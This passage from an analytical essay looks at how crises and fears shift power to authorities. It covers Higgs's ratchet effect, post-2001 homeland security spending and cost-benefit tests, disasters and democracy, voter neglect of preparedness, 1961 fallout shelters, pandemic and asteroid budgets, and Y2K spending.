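A church with a monopoly had less need to put on such a show, and this spared many people accused of witchcraft. The Spanish Inquisition permitted barely two dozen executions for harmful witchcraft, and Portugal executed only seven witches. But the Church used violence against other people to maintain its monopoly. Inquisitors in both countries hunted Protestants, as well as converts from Judaism and Islam whom they suspected of keeping their old religion.

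In 1648 the Peace of Westphalia fixed the religion of most territories in the Holy Roman Empire, which left the churches with much less to compete for. Witch trials soon fell sharply, as Leeson and Russ's theory predicts, but took about fifty more years to return to their pre-1550 level. Leeson and Russ suggest that people had come to expect churches to protect them from witches, which made it hard for the churches to stop. They do not test this idea, and the trials might have continued because many judges and villagers still believed in witches.

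## How governments and other authorities gain power after a crisis

Witch trials took about fifty years to return to their earlier level after the churches had lost most of their reason to hold them. Higgs described a similar pattern in governments, which he thought give up only some of the powers they acquire in an emergency. He named it after the ratchet, a device that lets a wheel turn forwards but not back. His book *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) traces the pattern through the history of the American federal government, mainly in the two world wars and the Great Depression.

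### The five stages

Higgs divided each episode into five stages. The table illustrates them with invented figures for government spending as a share of national income.

| Stage | What happens | Government's share of national income |
|---|---|---|
| Normality before the crisis | Government grows slowly | Rises by 1 point a decade, reaching 20 percent |
| Expansion | Government takes on new tasks and powers | Jumps to 45 percent |
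| Maturity | The emergency system stays in force | Stays at 45 percent |
| Retrenchment | Government gives up part of what it gained | Falls to 25 percent, ten years after the crisis began |
| Normality after the crisis | Slow growth resumes | Rises by 1 point a decade from 25 percent |

Without the crisis, the share would have reached 21 percent after those ten years, so the crisis added 4 points. Higgs claimed that this gap lasts, not that crises cause all government growth, since the slow growth would have happened anyway. If the share stayed at 25 percent for the next forty years, the old trend would catch up with it, and the government would be no larger than if the crisis had never happened. Higgs accepted that the crisis would then have had only a temporary effect.

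Higgs also distinguished between a government that does more of its usual work and one that gains authority over new kinds of decisions. A government that doubles its army by offering good wages spends more, but one that does so by conscripting people also gains the power to decide who must serve. He cared most about powers like conscription, which spending totals do not measure.

### Hidden costs and changed beliefs

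Higgs argued that a government at war doesn't necessarily need wider powers, because it could try to raise taxes and buy what it needs at market prices. He suggested that governments avoid doing so because it would show voters how much the war costs. Suppose an army needs a million more soldiers and would have to pay $50,000 a year each to attract volunteers. If it conscripts them for $20,000 each, the budget shows a cost of $20 billion instead of $50 billion, and the soldiers go without the other $30 billion. Price controls and rationing also hide costs. In an emergency, people want the government to act at once and have little patience for debate, so officials, whose motives Higgs allowed might be noble, are freer than usual to do what they think best.

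Other scholars had argued that the powers persist because the agencies that exercise them and the groups that benefit lobby against cuts. Higgs thought this was true but incomplete, partly because judges had also changed how they read the Constitution. He gave more weight to changes in people's beliefs about government. During a crisis, officials get better at administering the controls, and some businesses and workers do well under them. Everyone else sees that elections still take place and churches stay open, so earlier warnings of tyranny look exaggerated. People come to tolerate what they first saw as a temporary evil, and they accept it more readily in the next crisis.

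He traced several powers from one crisis to another. In 1917 Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act, which let the president restrict dealings in gold and foreign currency. In March 1933 Franklin Roosevelt used it to close the country's banks, the first step in taking the United States off the gold standard. In the 1890s, by contrast, President Cleveland had badly damaged his political standing by keeping the country on it. The government's War Labor Board supported workers' right to form unions and bargain collectively in 1918, and New Deal laws of 1933 and 1935 contained almost the same guarantees.

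The legal connection between 1917 and 1933 is clear, but the change in beliefs is less certain. Higgs presented it as a hypothesis that historians could test using politicians' private papers and congressional records. Years of bank failures and unemployment could have turned people against the gold standard even if they had forgotten the wartime controls.

People may also be right to change their minds. If they expected rationing to lead to dictatorship and it didn't, they have learned something true about rationing. A government may be right to keep a power that people have come to accept for this reason.

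### The dispute over the trend

The economist Warren Samuels objected that Higgs's explanation depended on a particular ideology and did not deal properly with alternatives. He also thought Higgs misunderstood how far government control already extends in an ordinary economy. For example, American courts often ordered workers to end strikes before the 1930s. When Congress protected unions, it changed which side the government's power helped, but it is debatable whether it increased that power. This objection does not affect clear cases such as conscription, but it means that any count of new powers depends on what one regards as government control.

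Government spending is easier to measure than power, but economists also disagree about how much crises increase it. Tyler Cowen pointed out that Sweden avoided both world wars and had a relatively mild depression, yet has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. He added that many Western governments were already growing before 1914, and that many grew considerably in the 1970s after a prosperous and fairly calm decade. In a debate on Econlib (2014), Bryan Caplan replied that the Second World War still affected Sweden's finances. Its government's share of national product rose by 25 percentage points during the war, compared with 35 in the United States.

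Cowen replied that Caplan's figures contradicted Higgs, because Swedish spending later returned to its long-run trend. Caplan thought the trend had become steeper in the 1930s, and he saw some ratchet after the war. The graph could not settle the disagreement, because the answer depends on which years are used to draw the trend line.

Higgs had already responded to objections like Cowen's in History News Network's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* (2008). He argued that spending is only one measure of government and that the most important legacies of a crisis are institutions and beliefs. He cited the ambitious young Americans who served in government during the Second World War, came to enjoy power and shaped foreign policy for decades. Higgs wrote that no econometrician could find such a legacy in statistics. He may be right, but that makes his claim hard to test. Researchers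 could partly test it by counting how many emergency laws are still in force ten or twenty years later.

Figures on the size of government give mixed support to Higgs's account. *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* (Hall and Yonk, 2025) reports that the number of federal employees rose from 1.9 million in 1950 to 3 million in 2024. The American population more than doubled over the same period, so the federal government now employs fewer people relative to the population. Employment in local government, which does not fight wars, grew much faster, from 3.5 million in 1955 to nearly 15 million. The growth of the Federal Register, where federal agencies publish their rules, fits Higgs's account better. It grew from about 9,500 pages in 1950 to 90,402 in 2023, though a page count does not measure how much the rules restrict anyone.

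Hall and Yonk also introduce a study by Yonk and Alec Stamm of relations between the United States and China since the 1970s. Yonk and Stamm argue that each government treats the other's new measures as a fresh crisis, so neither is likely to give up powers. The kings Tilly describes were in a similar position when their armies led their neighbours to raise armies too.

### Economic crises since 1975

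Finding out whether the ratchet is common requires evidence from more than one country. *Crisis, Ideology, and Interventionist Policy Ratchets* (Bjørnskov and Rode, 2019) covers crises of economic growth in 69 countries between 1975 and 2015. Government spending and regulation increased more after a crisis when a left-wing government was in office. The outcome therefore depended on what the people in power already wanted to do as well as on the crisis.

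In their published article, Bjørnskov and Rode also found some evidence that crisis policies tended to become permanent, whatever the ideology of later governments. An earlier version, *And Yet It Grows* (2016), covered 68 countries up to 2010 and claimed "clear evidence" of this ratchet effect in every policy area. According to a summary of that version, *And Yet It Grows. Crisis, Ideology, and Interventionist Policy Ratchets* (2017), right-wing governments tended not to reverse the growth in intervention when they returned to power, and cuts seemed possible only during long periods of economic growth.

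*Crises and government* (2018) reports that government was larger five years after a currency crisis and even larger after ten. This supports the claim that the growth lasts, but it does not show the partial retreat that Higgs described. The crises may have had slow effects, or something else may have kept government growing.

After a recession, part of the growth in government spending as a share of national income happens without any new decision. If a government spends 40 percent of national income and that income falls by 5 percent, the same spending becomes about 42 percent. Spending may also rise because people who lose their jobs claim benefits under existing laws. Recessions are therefore a poor guide to how governments grow after an alarm about terrorism or disease, when they have to decide how to respond.

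### Homeland security after 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people and led to a large expansion of domestic security in the United States. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, believes the "War on Terror" encourages government to grow in every respect, and considers Higgs's account crucial for understanding it.

The US government's role in domestic security grew quickly after the September 11 attacks. Before the attacks, airlines were responsible for screening passengers and hired private companies to do it. In November 2001 Congress gave the job to a new federal agency, the Transportation Security Administration, which hired more than 50,000 screeners in about a year. President George W. Bush requested $37.7 billion for homeland security in 2003, up from $19.5 billion in 2002. He at first resisted calls for a new department, but in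 November 2002 he signed the law that created the Department of Homeland Security, which began work in 2003 with about 180,000 employees.

Most of those employees already worked for the government, because the department combined all or part of 22 existing agencies, including the Coast Guard, the Customs Service and the Federal Emergency Management Agency. Its size therefore overstates how much the government grew. Airport screening is a better example of Higgs's ratchet, because the federal government took over work that private companies had done.

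Screening also takes up passengers' time, which budgets don't record. If 800 million passengers a year each lose ten minutes, they lose about 133 million hours altogether. Higgs's theory predicts that governments will favour policies whose burdens are hidden like this. But officials also had a simpler reason to tighten screening, since 19 hijackers had just passed through it.

The government has since given up some of its new powers. In 2015 Congress ended the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. In 2025 the TSA dropped its general rule, dating from 2006, that passengers must take off their shoes. The TSA itself remains and costs more than $10 billion a year. Passengers pay part of this through a fee. In 2013 Congress increased the fee and diverted some of the money to reducing the federal deficit. The federal backstop for terrorism insurance fits the ratchet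 less well, because Congress kept it but made insurers bear more of the risk.

The Department of Homeland Security has also grown for reasons unrelated to terrorism. In 2025 Congress gave it roughly an additional $165 billion over several years, largely for border security, detention and deportation. Immigration had been part of the department's work from the beginning, so this was not a new use of powers meant for terrorists. However, the spending makes the department's total budget a poor measure of what the government spends because of the 2001 attacks.

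It is also unclear whether these institutions have outlasted the fear that produced them. In Gallup's polls, worry about becoming a victim of terrorism fell within months of the attacks, but more than a third of Americans were still worried ten years later. The department could have survived because the public still wants it, because the danger continues, or because its employees and contractors resist cuts. To decide whether the spending is worthwhile, we need to compare its cost with the harm it prevents.

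### The break-even test

Nobody knows how many attacks would have taken place without the new security measures. The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart dealt with this problem in *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011) by asking how many attacks there would have to be for the spending to pay for itself:

attacks needed per year = yearly cost / (loss per attack × share prevented)

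They put the increase in yearly government spending on domestic security since 2001 at about $75 billion. They assumed that the older measures would have stopped half of all attacks and that the new ones stopped another 45 percent, which they considered generous. For the size of an attack, they used the car bomb that failed to explode in New York's Times Square in 2010, and assumed that a successful attack of that kind would cause $100 million in losses:

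$75 billion / ($100 million × 0.45) ≈ 1,667

So for the spending to break even, terrorists would otherwise have to carry out 1,667 such attacks a year, or more than four a day. The new measures would then stop 750 of them and save $75 billion. Mueller later published a collection of about fifty cases of Islamist terrorism or plots against the United States from the decade after 2001, or roughly five a year.

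The result depends heavily on the size of the attack. The table repeats the calculation for larger losses.

| Loss per attack | Attacks needed for the spending to break even |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 1,667 a year |
| $1 billion | 167 a year |
| $5 billion | 33 a year |
| $200 billion, a high estimate for the 2001 attacks | One every 14 months |
| $5 trillion, such as a nuclear attack on a major city | One every 30 years |

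Someone who thinks terrorists would otherwise destroy a city every 30 years could therefore defend the whole $75 billion, but only if the assumed share of attacks prevented also holds for attacks of that kind. Airport screeners would not stop a nuclear bomb that arrived by ship, so this argument supports searching cargo or guarding nuclear material more than it supports screening passengers.

One objection to Mueller and Stewart is that the most successful security leaves no record, because someone who decides not to attack for fear of being caught never appears in a list of plots. The formula accounts for deterrence, since the 1,667 attacks include any that security would deter. But the five plots a year that investigators know about are a minimum, and we can't tell from them how many people gave up the idea of attacking.

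Terrorists who find airports too well guarded can attack shopping centres and trains, which anyone can enter without a search. If airport security had deterred hundreds of attacks a year, we would expect many of them to have taken place somewhere easier. Few did, which is some indirect evidence that there were not hundreds of capable attackers. We can infer less from this about intelligence work and policing, which could have stopped the same people wherever they planned to strike.

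Deterrence also depends on what attackers believe. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had smuggled fake explosives or banned weapons past TSA screeners in 67 of 70 tests. If the report was right, screening was poor at catching skilled smugglers. It may still have discouraged attackers who didn't know how often it failed.

Another reply is that $100 million is too low because an attack disrupts society far beyond the place where it happens. After the 2001 attacks, people avoided flying, businesses lost customers, and the country went to war in Afghanistan. Under the same formula, with five attacks a year, the spending would break even if each attack would have caused about $33 billion in damage, more than 300 times the figure for Times Square. A few attacks might do that much harm, but most of the plots in Mueller's collection were small or badly planned.

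It is also unclear how much of this disruption to count, because some of it comes from the attack and some from how the government and public choose to respond. If officials include the cost of an overreaction in the loss per attack, a more alarmed country will seem to need more protection, even though a calmer response might reduce the loss at little cost.

The test is more useful for single measures than for homeland security as a whole. In a 2008 study of aviation security, Stewart and Mueller compared two measures prompted by fear of the same danger. They estimated that stronger cockpit doors cost $40 million a year, or $800,000 for each life saved, which implies about 50 lives saved a year. The Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts armed officers on flights, cost $900 million a year, or $180 million for each life saved, which implies about 5 lives saved a year. American regulators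 generally consider several million dollars per life a reasonable price, so the doors passed the test easily and the marshals failed.

In 2010 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, reviewed how the Department of Homeland Security analysed risk. It found that so far only the methods for natural disasters were good enough to support the department's decisions. The department had received large budgets for seven years without being able to show which parts of them reduced the danger most.

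### Earthquakes in Italy and floods in Egypt

It is hard to measure how wars and terrorist attacks affect government power because governments can help cause them and much else changes at the same time. Natural disasters avoid part of this problem, since a ruler cannot cause an earthquake to gain power. Researchers can therefore compare places that had an earthquake with similar places that did not.

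*Earthquakes, Religion, and Transition to Self-Government in Italian Cities* (Belloc, Drago and Galbiati, 2015) applied this idea to 121 cities in northern and central Italy between 1000 and 1300. In 70 of them, a bishop was both the political ruler and the head of the local church. Secular lords, such as counts, ruled the other 51. During this period, many cities replaced their rulers with a commune, a form of self-government with elected consuls and a council of citizens.

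People at the time believed earthquakes expressed God's anger, and they turned to the clergy to make peace with him. The day after an earthquake hit Modena in 1222, the bishop led the citizens in a procession through the city to purify it. Pope Honorius III blamed the earthquake on heretics in Brescia and ordered the destruction of their houses. If such events strengthened religious leaders, earthquakes should have delayed the formation of communes in cities ruled by bishops but not in those ruled by counts.

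Belloc and colleagues found that in the first five years after an earthquake, the yearly chance of becoming a commune fell by 0.85 percentage points in bishops' cities relative to other cities. The average yearly chance over the whole period was about 0.3 percent, though it was higher in the twelfth century, when most of the changes took place. They estimate that an earthquake reduced the chance in a bishop's city to about zero. They found no comparable drop in cities with secular rulers.

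The delay also followed tremors that people felt but that caused no damage, which counts against the explanation that cities put off political change because they were busy rebuilding. The estimated effect was 0.70 percentage points for these tremors and 1.56 for destructive earthquakes, a difference that could be due to chance. Belloc and colleagues also found that earthquakes led to more building and decoration of churches in bishops' cities than elsewhere, which fits an increase in religious feeling.

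The evidence depends heavily on one event. The earthquake of 1117 affected 92 of the 121 cities, and without it the estimated effect shrinks to 0.26 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. Also, because medieval records are incomplete, Belloc and colleagues assumed that if several cities recorded an earthquake, the cities between them had felt it too. This raised their count of times an earthquake hit a city from 102 to 274. To check whether chance could explain the result, they randomly assigned imaginary earthquakes to the cities 10,000 times. Only about 1 percent of these trials produced an effect as large as the one they had estimated.

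Fear of God's anger helped the bishops keep power only temporarily. The effect disappeared within ten years, and many of their cities later became communes anyway.

Eric Chaney's *Revolt on the Nile* (2013) found that disasters helped religious leaders in medieval Egypt. Farming depended on the yearly flood of the Nile, and a flood that was much too high or too low could ruin the harvest. Chaney compared centuries of flood records with the careers of Egypt's highest religious judges. Rulers were less likely to replace the judge in years with abnormal floods, and spending on religious buildings rose relative to spending on other buildings.

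Historical sources mention more unrest in those years, but Chaney found no increase in his indirect measure of popular religious feeling. He concluded that the judge gained influence because he could help organise a revolt, which made it risky for the ruler to offend him. Chaney's explanation depends on the ruler having reason to be afraid, whereas in the Italian study frightened people gave the bishop more authority.

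### Storms and island governments

In *Storm Autocracies*, Rahman, Anbarci and Ulubaşoğlu (2022) looked for similar effects in modern island countries. A hurricane can cross most of a small island and affect nearly everyone, but in a large country it may leave national politics unchanged. They compared islands that had storms between 1950 and 2020 with islands that had none, such as Iceland and Singapore. They allowed for lasting differences between countries, events that affected all countries in the same year, and each country's long-term trend.

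Rahman and colleagues found that a storm lowered an island country's score on Polity2, a widely used measure of democracy, by about 4 percent in the following year. They found no such effect in the average landlocked or coastal country.

Rahman and colleagues explain the result as a bargain. After a storm, people need food and shelter and may revolt if they get no help. The government provides relief while restricting political rights, and people put up with the restrictions because they need the relief. The researchers present evidence that governments restricted political rights after storms, and that foreign disaster aid probably helped pay for the relief. They considered and rejected coups and elections as other explanations.

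One historical example is Rafael Trujillo, who became president of the Dominican Republic in 1930. Less than four weeks later, a hurricane killed about 2,000 people in the capital. Congress suspended constitutional guarantees and let him take whatever steps he thought necessary. He organised relief quickly but kept the country under martial law until 1934, by which time he had silenced the opposition or driven it underground. However, Trujillo had come to power through the army and might have become a dictator even without the hurricane.

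### Disasters that weakened rulers

Other disasters have helped a government's opponents. Mexico had an authoritarian government when an earthquake killed thousands of people there in 1985. The press criticised officials for incompetence and corruption, and the ruling party eventually had to recognise opposition groups, which played an important part in the recovery. *Political Consequences of Natural Disasters* (Rydén, Povitkina and colleagues, 2024) describes this case and cites several earlier studies in which democracy scores rose after disasters. Rahman himself co-wrote two of them. Brückner and Ciccone found that democratic institutions in sub-Saharan Africa improved after droughts reduced people's incomes. One explanation is that people with less income have less to lose by demanding change.

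Rydén and colleagues suspected that disasters affect democratic institutions in different ways that overall democracy scores do not show. They therefore examined elections, political competition, civil society and freedom of expression separately, using data from 170 countries between 1960 and 2019. Freedom of expression and participation in civil society improved after disasters. The evidence for greater political competition was weaker, and elections became no freer or fairer. The improvements were short-lived.

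Beacham and Hafner-Burton (2024), in *Climate Disasters Are Putting Democracies to the Test*, studied nearly 100 democracies from the 1970s to 2021 and found that natural disasters made a decline in democracy 1.5 times more likely. They mainly blame emergency measures, which can be hard to reverse and can get governments used to limiting freedoms. The effect was strongest where the state had little capacity to respond to people's complaints.

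These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the studies covered different groups of countries and a disaster could easily have different effects in each. Beacham and Hafner-Burton studied only democracies, which have freedoms to lose. Rydén and colleagues also included dictatorships, where even a little public criticism can count as an improvement. Rahman and colleagues studied small islands, where a single storm can leave most of the population dependent on the government.

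### Who benefits

The authorities that gained power usually controlled something people badly needed after the disaster. Trujillo controlled food and shelter, and the bishops controlled the ceremonies that were supposed to calm God. Counts had no such role after an earthquake and gained nothing. In Mexico, citizens and opposition groups provided much of the help, so the ruling party could not make people depend on it.

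Whether authorities gain power after a disaster also depends on whether people blame them for it. People who believed that God sent earthquakes to punish sin had no reason to hold their bishop responsible, but people in Mexico could see that officials had been incompetent. Modern voters sometimes punish a government even for weather it could not control. Rahman and colleagues cite research finding that fewer voters do so when the government responds vigorously, so a leader can limit the political damage, and perhaps benefit, by organising good relief.

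The ability to provide relief can therefore have opposite effects. Beacham and Hafner-Burton think that capable states can avoid unrest and have less reason to use repression, citing Germany's response to the 2021 floods. In Rahman and colleagues' account, effective relief persuades people to accept repression. The difference may depend on whether courts, newspapers and opposition parties can keep working during an emergency. Germany had them in 2021, while Trujillo removed them within four years.

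How much power a government gains after a disaster probably also depends on what it wanted beforehand. Bjørnskov and Rode found that left-wing governments expanded the state more after an economic crisis. Similarly, a leader who already wants to weaken the courts may use a storm as a reason to do it, while another leader would not.

Almost all of this research concerns disasters that had already happened. A hurricane creates hunger, homelessness and debt as well as fear, and any of these can make people depend on a government. A warning about a danger that has not arrived creates only fear and whatever protection people buy because of it. The political effects of storms may therefore be a poor guide to the effects of warnings.

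The Italian tremors that caused no damage come closest to showing the effect of fear alone. They still seem to have kept bishops in power for several years. But people had felt the ground move, and almost everyone believed they knew what it meant. Anyone warning of an event that nobody has experienced would first have to convince people that the danger exists.

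## Rare dangers that get too little protection

Fear of rare dangers does not reliably give power to those who protect against them. Even people who have lived through a flood seldom reward politicians for preparing for the next one, for example by building levees. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that American voters rewarded presidents for relief after a disaster but not for preparing beforehand.

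### Votes for relief, none for preparedness

Healy and Malhotra combined the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending in more than 3,000 counties. They counted payments such as compensation for lost crops as relief, and work such as flood control as preparedness. They tested whether the president's party did better where the federal government had spent more in the three years before the election. Because they compared each county with its own earlier record and allowed for national swings, a county that always floods or always votes Republican could not distort the result.

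When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, even when a project started and finished within one presidential term.

To find out what voters were passing up, Healy and Malhotra estimated how much damage preparedness prevents. Counties that spent 1 percent more on it over two four-year election cycles had 0.105 percent less damage in the next cycle. Damage averaged $47.0 billion a cycle, and the extra 1 percent of spending cost $6.7 million:

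0.105% × $47.0 billion ≈ $49.4 million

$49.4 million / $6.7 million ≈ $7.37 saved per dollar

Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on disaster preparedness prevents $7.37 in damage in the first election cycle. Projects such as levees keep preventing damage in later cycles. Assuming 4 percent interest and 6 percent wear a year, each later cycle's saving is worth about 68 percent of the one before, and the total comes to about $15 per dollar. The $7.37 estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about $1.60 to $13. It is also an average over past projects, so the next project might save less if governments have already built the most urgent ones.

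A president who spends $1 million on disaster preparedness might prevent $15 million in damage without winning any votes. Spending the same amount on disaster relief would win about 37 votes. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

Only relief paid directly to individuals won votes. Money for clearing debris, which benefits a whole town, won no more votes than preparedness spending. That suggests voters respond more to being paid directly than to disaster relief in general. But almost no preparedness money went to individuals, so the data can't show whether voters would reward a grant for, say, storm shutters.

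Other researchers doubt that voters are indifferent. According to The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor found in 2022 that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. Both findings could be right, because a voter may want better levees but not know on election day who paid for them.

A disaster can increase demand for protection for a while. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 64 percent of California's voters approved $4.1 billion in borrowing for flood control, although experts had warned about the state's levees well before the storm. In New Orleans that year, 30 percent of residents named levees and flood walls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent named hurricane protection as their top concern. The second question was narrower, so these figures exaggerate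 the decline, but Healy and Malhotra found the same pattern in earlier storms. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the government began strengthening New Orleans's defences and planned to finish in 1978, but the work was still incomplete when Katrina hit in 2005.

### The fallout shelters few people bought

On 25 July 1961 President Kennedy warned on television that the Berlin crisis might lead to war. American Heritage's *The fallout-shelter craze of 1961* (1980) puts his audience at 50 million. He urged families to protect themselves, and many firms were ready to sell them fallout shelters, which block radiation from the dust of a nuclear explosion. *The Struggle to Sell Survival* (2019), a history of the business, reports that the number of government-approved distributors rose from 51 to 351 between July and December. Thousands of other firms sold shelters without approval. A swimming-pool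 company in Las Vegas turned one of its pool designs upside down and called it a shelter.

Americans bought an estimated 200,000 shelter kits in 1961 and 1962, when the population was about 180 million. By the start of 1963, about 600 shelter companies had filed for bankruptcy.

James Byrne, a plywood dealer in Detroit, bought shelter kits for $433 each to sell at $725. The manufacturer had told him that two men could assemble one in two to four hours. His workmen needed ten, and then found that filling the walls with sand would take ten more. He offered door-to-door salesmen $100 for each sale, and they made none. In October 1962, the day after Kennedy announced that there were Soviet missiles in Cuba, Byrne put a shelter on a truck, cut the price by $100 and parked it where shoppers would see it. Nobody bought it, and he eventually gave it away.

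Some contractors who built the shelters themselves did well in late 1961. One in Orlando averaged two sales a day at $2,195. A 1963 national survey also found more shelters than kit sales suggest. *Some Public Views on Civil Defense Programs* (Nehnevajsa, Brodie and colleagues, 1964) reported that 2.2 percent of respondents had set one up, which implies roughly 1.2 million shelters among the country's approximately 55 million households. The figure rests on only 31 people, some of whom may have counted a reinforced basement. Even by this count, about 98 percent of respondents had no shelter of their own.

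People did take precautions that cost far less than a shelter. TIME's *Civil Defense: One in Five Getting Ready* reported a Gallup poll finding that 12 million families had done something to prepare for an atomic attack, and 9 million of them had stored food. Most banks were reluctant to lend for a shelter even with a government guarantee, according to TIME's *Civil Defense: The Sheltered Life*.

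Historians disagree about how far cost and apathy explain the poor sales. Kenneth Rose, who wrote a book on the shelters, blamed fatalism, apathy and scepticism. *The Struggle to Sell Survival* puts more weight on distrust of the sellers. Arthur Doolittle of Long Island agreed to pay $1,250 to a salesman who claimed to speak for the government. The company disconnected its phone and never finished his shelter. Other people accused salesmen of profiteering, or told them that more shelters would make war more likely.

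The shelters were credence goods, since only a nuclear war could show buyers whether they worked. Many Americans may have judged, correctly, that a basement lined with sand would not help a family living near a target, so the poor sales don't prove that they underestimated the danger.

The public was more willing to let the government provide protection. In the 1963 survey, 48.2 percent of respondents wanted the country to spend more on civil defence than they thought it was spending, and 5.5 percent wanted it to spend less. Their median guess at current spending was about $869 million a year. The administration was asking Congress for only $300 million. The House passed the shelter bill, but the Senate shelved it in 1964. The civil-defence agencies survived anyway. *The Lessons of Civil Defense Federalism for the Homeland Security Era* (Roberts, 2014) notes that they also responded to floods,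 fires and hurricanes, which gave them work whether or not the Soviet Union attacked.

### Pandemics and asteroids

Since 1900 the world has had four influenza pandemics and Covid-19, or about one pandemic every 25 years. An asteroid at least 140 metres across hits the Earth about once in 20,000 years. Preparing for pandemics costs far more than looking for asteroids, as it would if budgets followed expected loss. But the two budgets have changed in ways you wouldn't expect from either the odds or public fear.

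The main federal grant that helps American states prepare for health emergencies was $940 million in 2002, after the anthrax letters of autumn 2001. By 2020 it had fallen to $675 million. Covid-19 then killed more than a million Americans, and Congress approved about $4.6 trillion in relief. In 2021 the White House proposed a $65 billion plan to prepare for future pandemics, but Congress never fully funded it. The grant to the states was $735 million in 2023, still less than in 2002 even before adjusting for inflation. In 2025 the health department cancelled nearly $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the type that had reached the public fastest in 2020.

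Health agencies used extraordinary powers during the pandemic but did not keep many of them. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention banned many evictions in 2020, and the Supreme Court ended the ban in 2021. More than half the states passed laws restricting health officials' emergency powers. The World Health Organization's members adopted a pandemic agreement in 2025, but it gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns or vaccinations, and the United States left the organisation in January 2026. This is close to the reverse of Higgs's ratchet. The crisis was enormous, but many people came to resent the health agencies as well as fear the disease.

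NASA's asteroid programme is tiny by comparison and has had steadier support. Its budget grew from about $4 million in 2009 to $40 million in 2014, and rose much further when NASA began building NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will search for asteroids. The table uses figures from NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025).

| Year | Planetary defence | NEO Surveyor's share | Everything else |
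|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $296.7 million | $255.7 million | $41.0 million |
| 2026, requested | $304.2 million | $266.3 million | $37.9 million |
| 2027, planned | $346.3 million | $305.5 million | $40.8 million |
| 2028, planned | $81.0 million | $37.1 million | $43.9 million |

Most of the money is for one telescope, NEO Surveyor, and NASA plans to spend much less after its launch. Congress provided $300 million for the telescope for 2026, more than the White House requested, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. AGU (2026), an association of Earth and space scientists, reports that a committee's bill for 2027 includes $283.7 million to keep the launch on schedule.

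The rare danger of an asteroid impact does, in a small way, bring money to people who study it. The White House wanted to cut NASA's science budget for 2026 to $3.9 billion, from $7.3 billion the year before (Congressional Research Service, 2026), but it requested slightly more for planetary defence than NASA spent in 2024. The leader of OSIRIS-APEX, a mission to the asteroid Apophis, told the Arizona Daily Star that the mission's value for planetary defence had helped to save it.

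People also defer to asteroid hunters, because they can state a probability and then correct it. In January 2025 they gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 a small chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The Space Review's *An asteroid's threatened impact may still impact planetary defense* (2025) explains that such odds are common for newly found asteroids, whose orbits astronomers know only roughly. The estimate rose to about 3 percent in February, and further observations then ruled out an impact. Members of Congress cited the need to find such objects when they questioned proposed cuts to NASA's budget, according to Live Science's *US Representatives worry Trump's NASA budget plan will make it harder to track dangerous asteroids*. But NASA had chosen to build its NEO Surveyor telescope years before the scare. NASA's asteroid office also cannot order anyone to evacuate a city or stay at home.

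A small budget doesn't by itself mean neglect. If NASA spent $80 million a year and an asteroid of at least 140 metres hit the Earth every 20,000 years, the agency would spend $1.6 trillion per impact. A hit on a large city could cost more than that, but most impacts would be in the ocean or thinly populated areas. Larger asteroids strengthen the case for searching, although astronomers have already found most of those big enough to threaten the whole world. The case that governments neglect pandemics is much stronger.

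### The Year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they would have treated 2000 as 1900. Banks might have miscalculated interest, and machines that relied on dates might have stopped. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* puts the cost of preparing at about $300 billion worldwide. The failures in January 2000 were mostly minor, though the United States lost the use of a spy satellite for a few days.

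The economist John Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, judged most Y2K spending unproductive or at least misdirected. Sceptics pointed to countries such as Russia and China, which had spent little and had few problems (The Irish Times, *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise*). If the danger had been as great as the computer industry claimed, those countries should have suffered.

Defenders of the Y2K repairs replied that the countries were not comparable. International Data Corporation, a market research company, estimated that the world had overspent by $70 billion. Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's Y2K Readiness Commission, told Chris Barton of the *New Zealand Herald* that the company had looked at Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam, which depended much less on technology than New Zealand did. The comparison with Italy and Spain is harder to dismiss, but the CFO's *Y2K aftermath*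 (2000) argues that large companies there did make repairs, even though their governments were less active in public, and that countries which started late learned from those that had paid to go first.

Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre conceded that the Pentagon may also have wrongly assumed that other countries used computers as Americans did, according to *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*, a news report that the Cult Education Institute republished. The Gambia, however, did have major problems, as *Rankin On Thursday* pointed out to people who thought the Y2K bug was a hoax.

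Comparing firms within one country avoids some of these difficulties. Quiggin's *Y2K* describes an official American review that praised the repair programme but concluded that small businesses had been right to wait and fix whatever broke. A shop can write invoices by hand for a week, but a bank can't do that for millions of accounts. Some of the spending was therefore unnecessary, particularly on simple systems whose failure would have done little harm, but this doesn't justify the claim that consultants invented the problem. If both estimates are roughly right, even International Data Corporation's $70 billion is less than a quarter of what the world spent.

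Engineers could have gathered much better evidence by running unrepaired copies of programs with the clock set forward to January 2000 and recording what failed. Some firms ran such tests on their own systems, but governments did not collect enough results to show what the Y2K repairs had prevented. Quiggin notes that the Australian Senate's report on the country's $12 billion programme was five pages long.

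The Y2K repair industry did not become a permanent authority. The American president's council on the problem and the international centre that coordinated national efforts both closed within months of the start of 2000. Some repair companies, most notably Indian software firms, kept their customers by selling them other services, since nobody could sell another repair for a date that had passed.

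### The preparedness paradox

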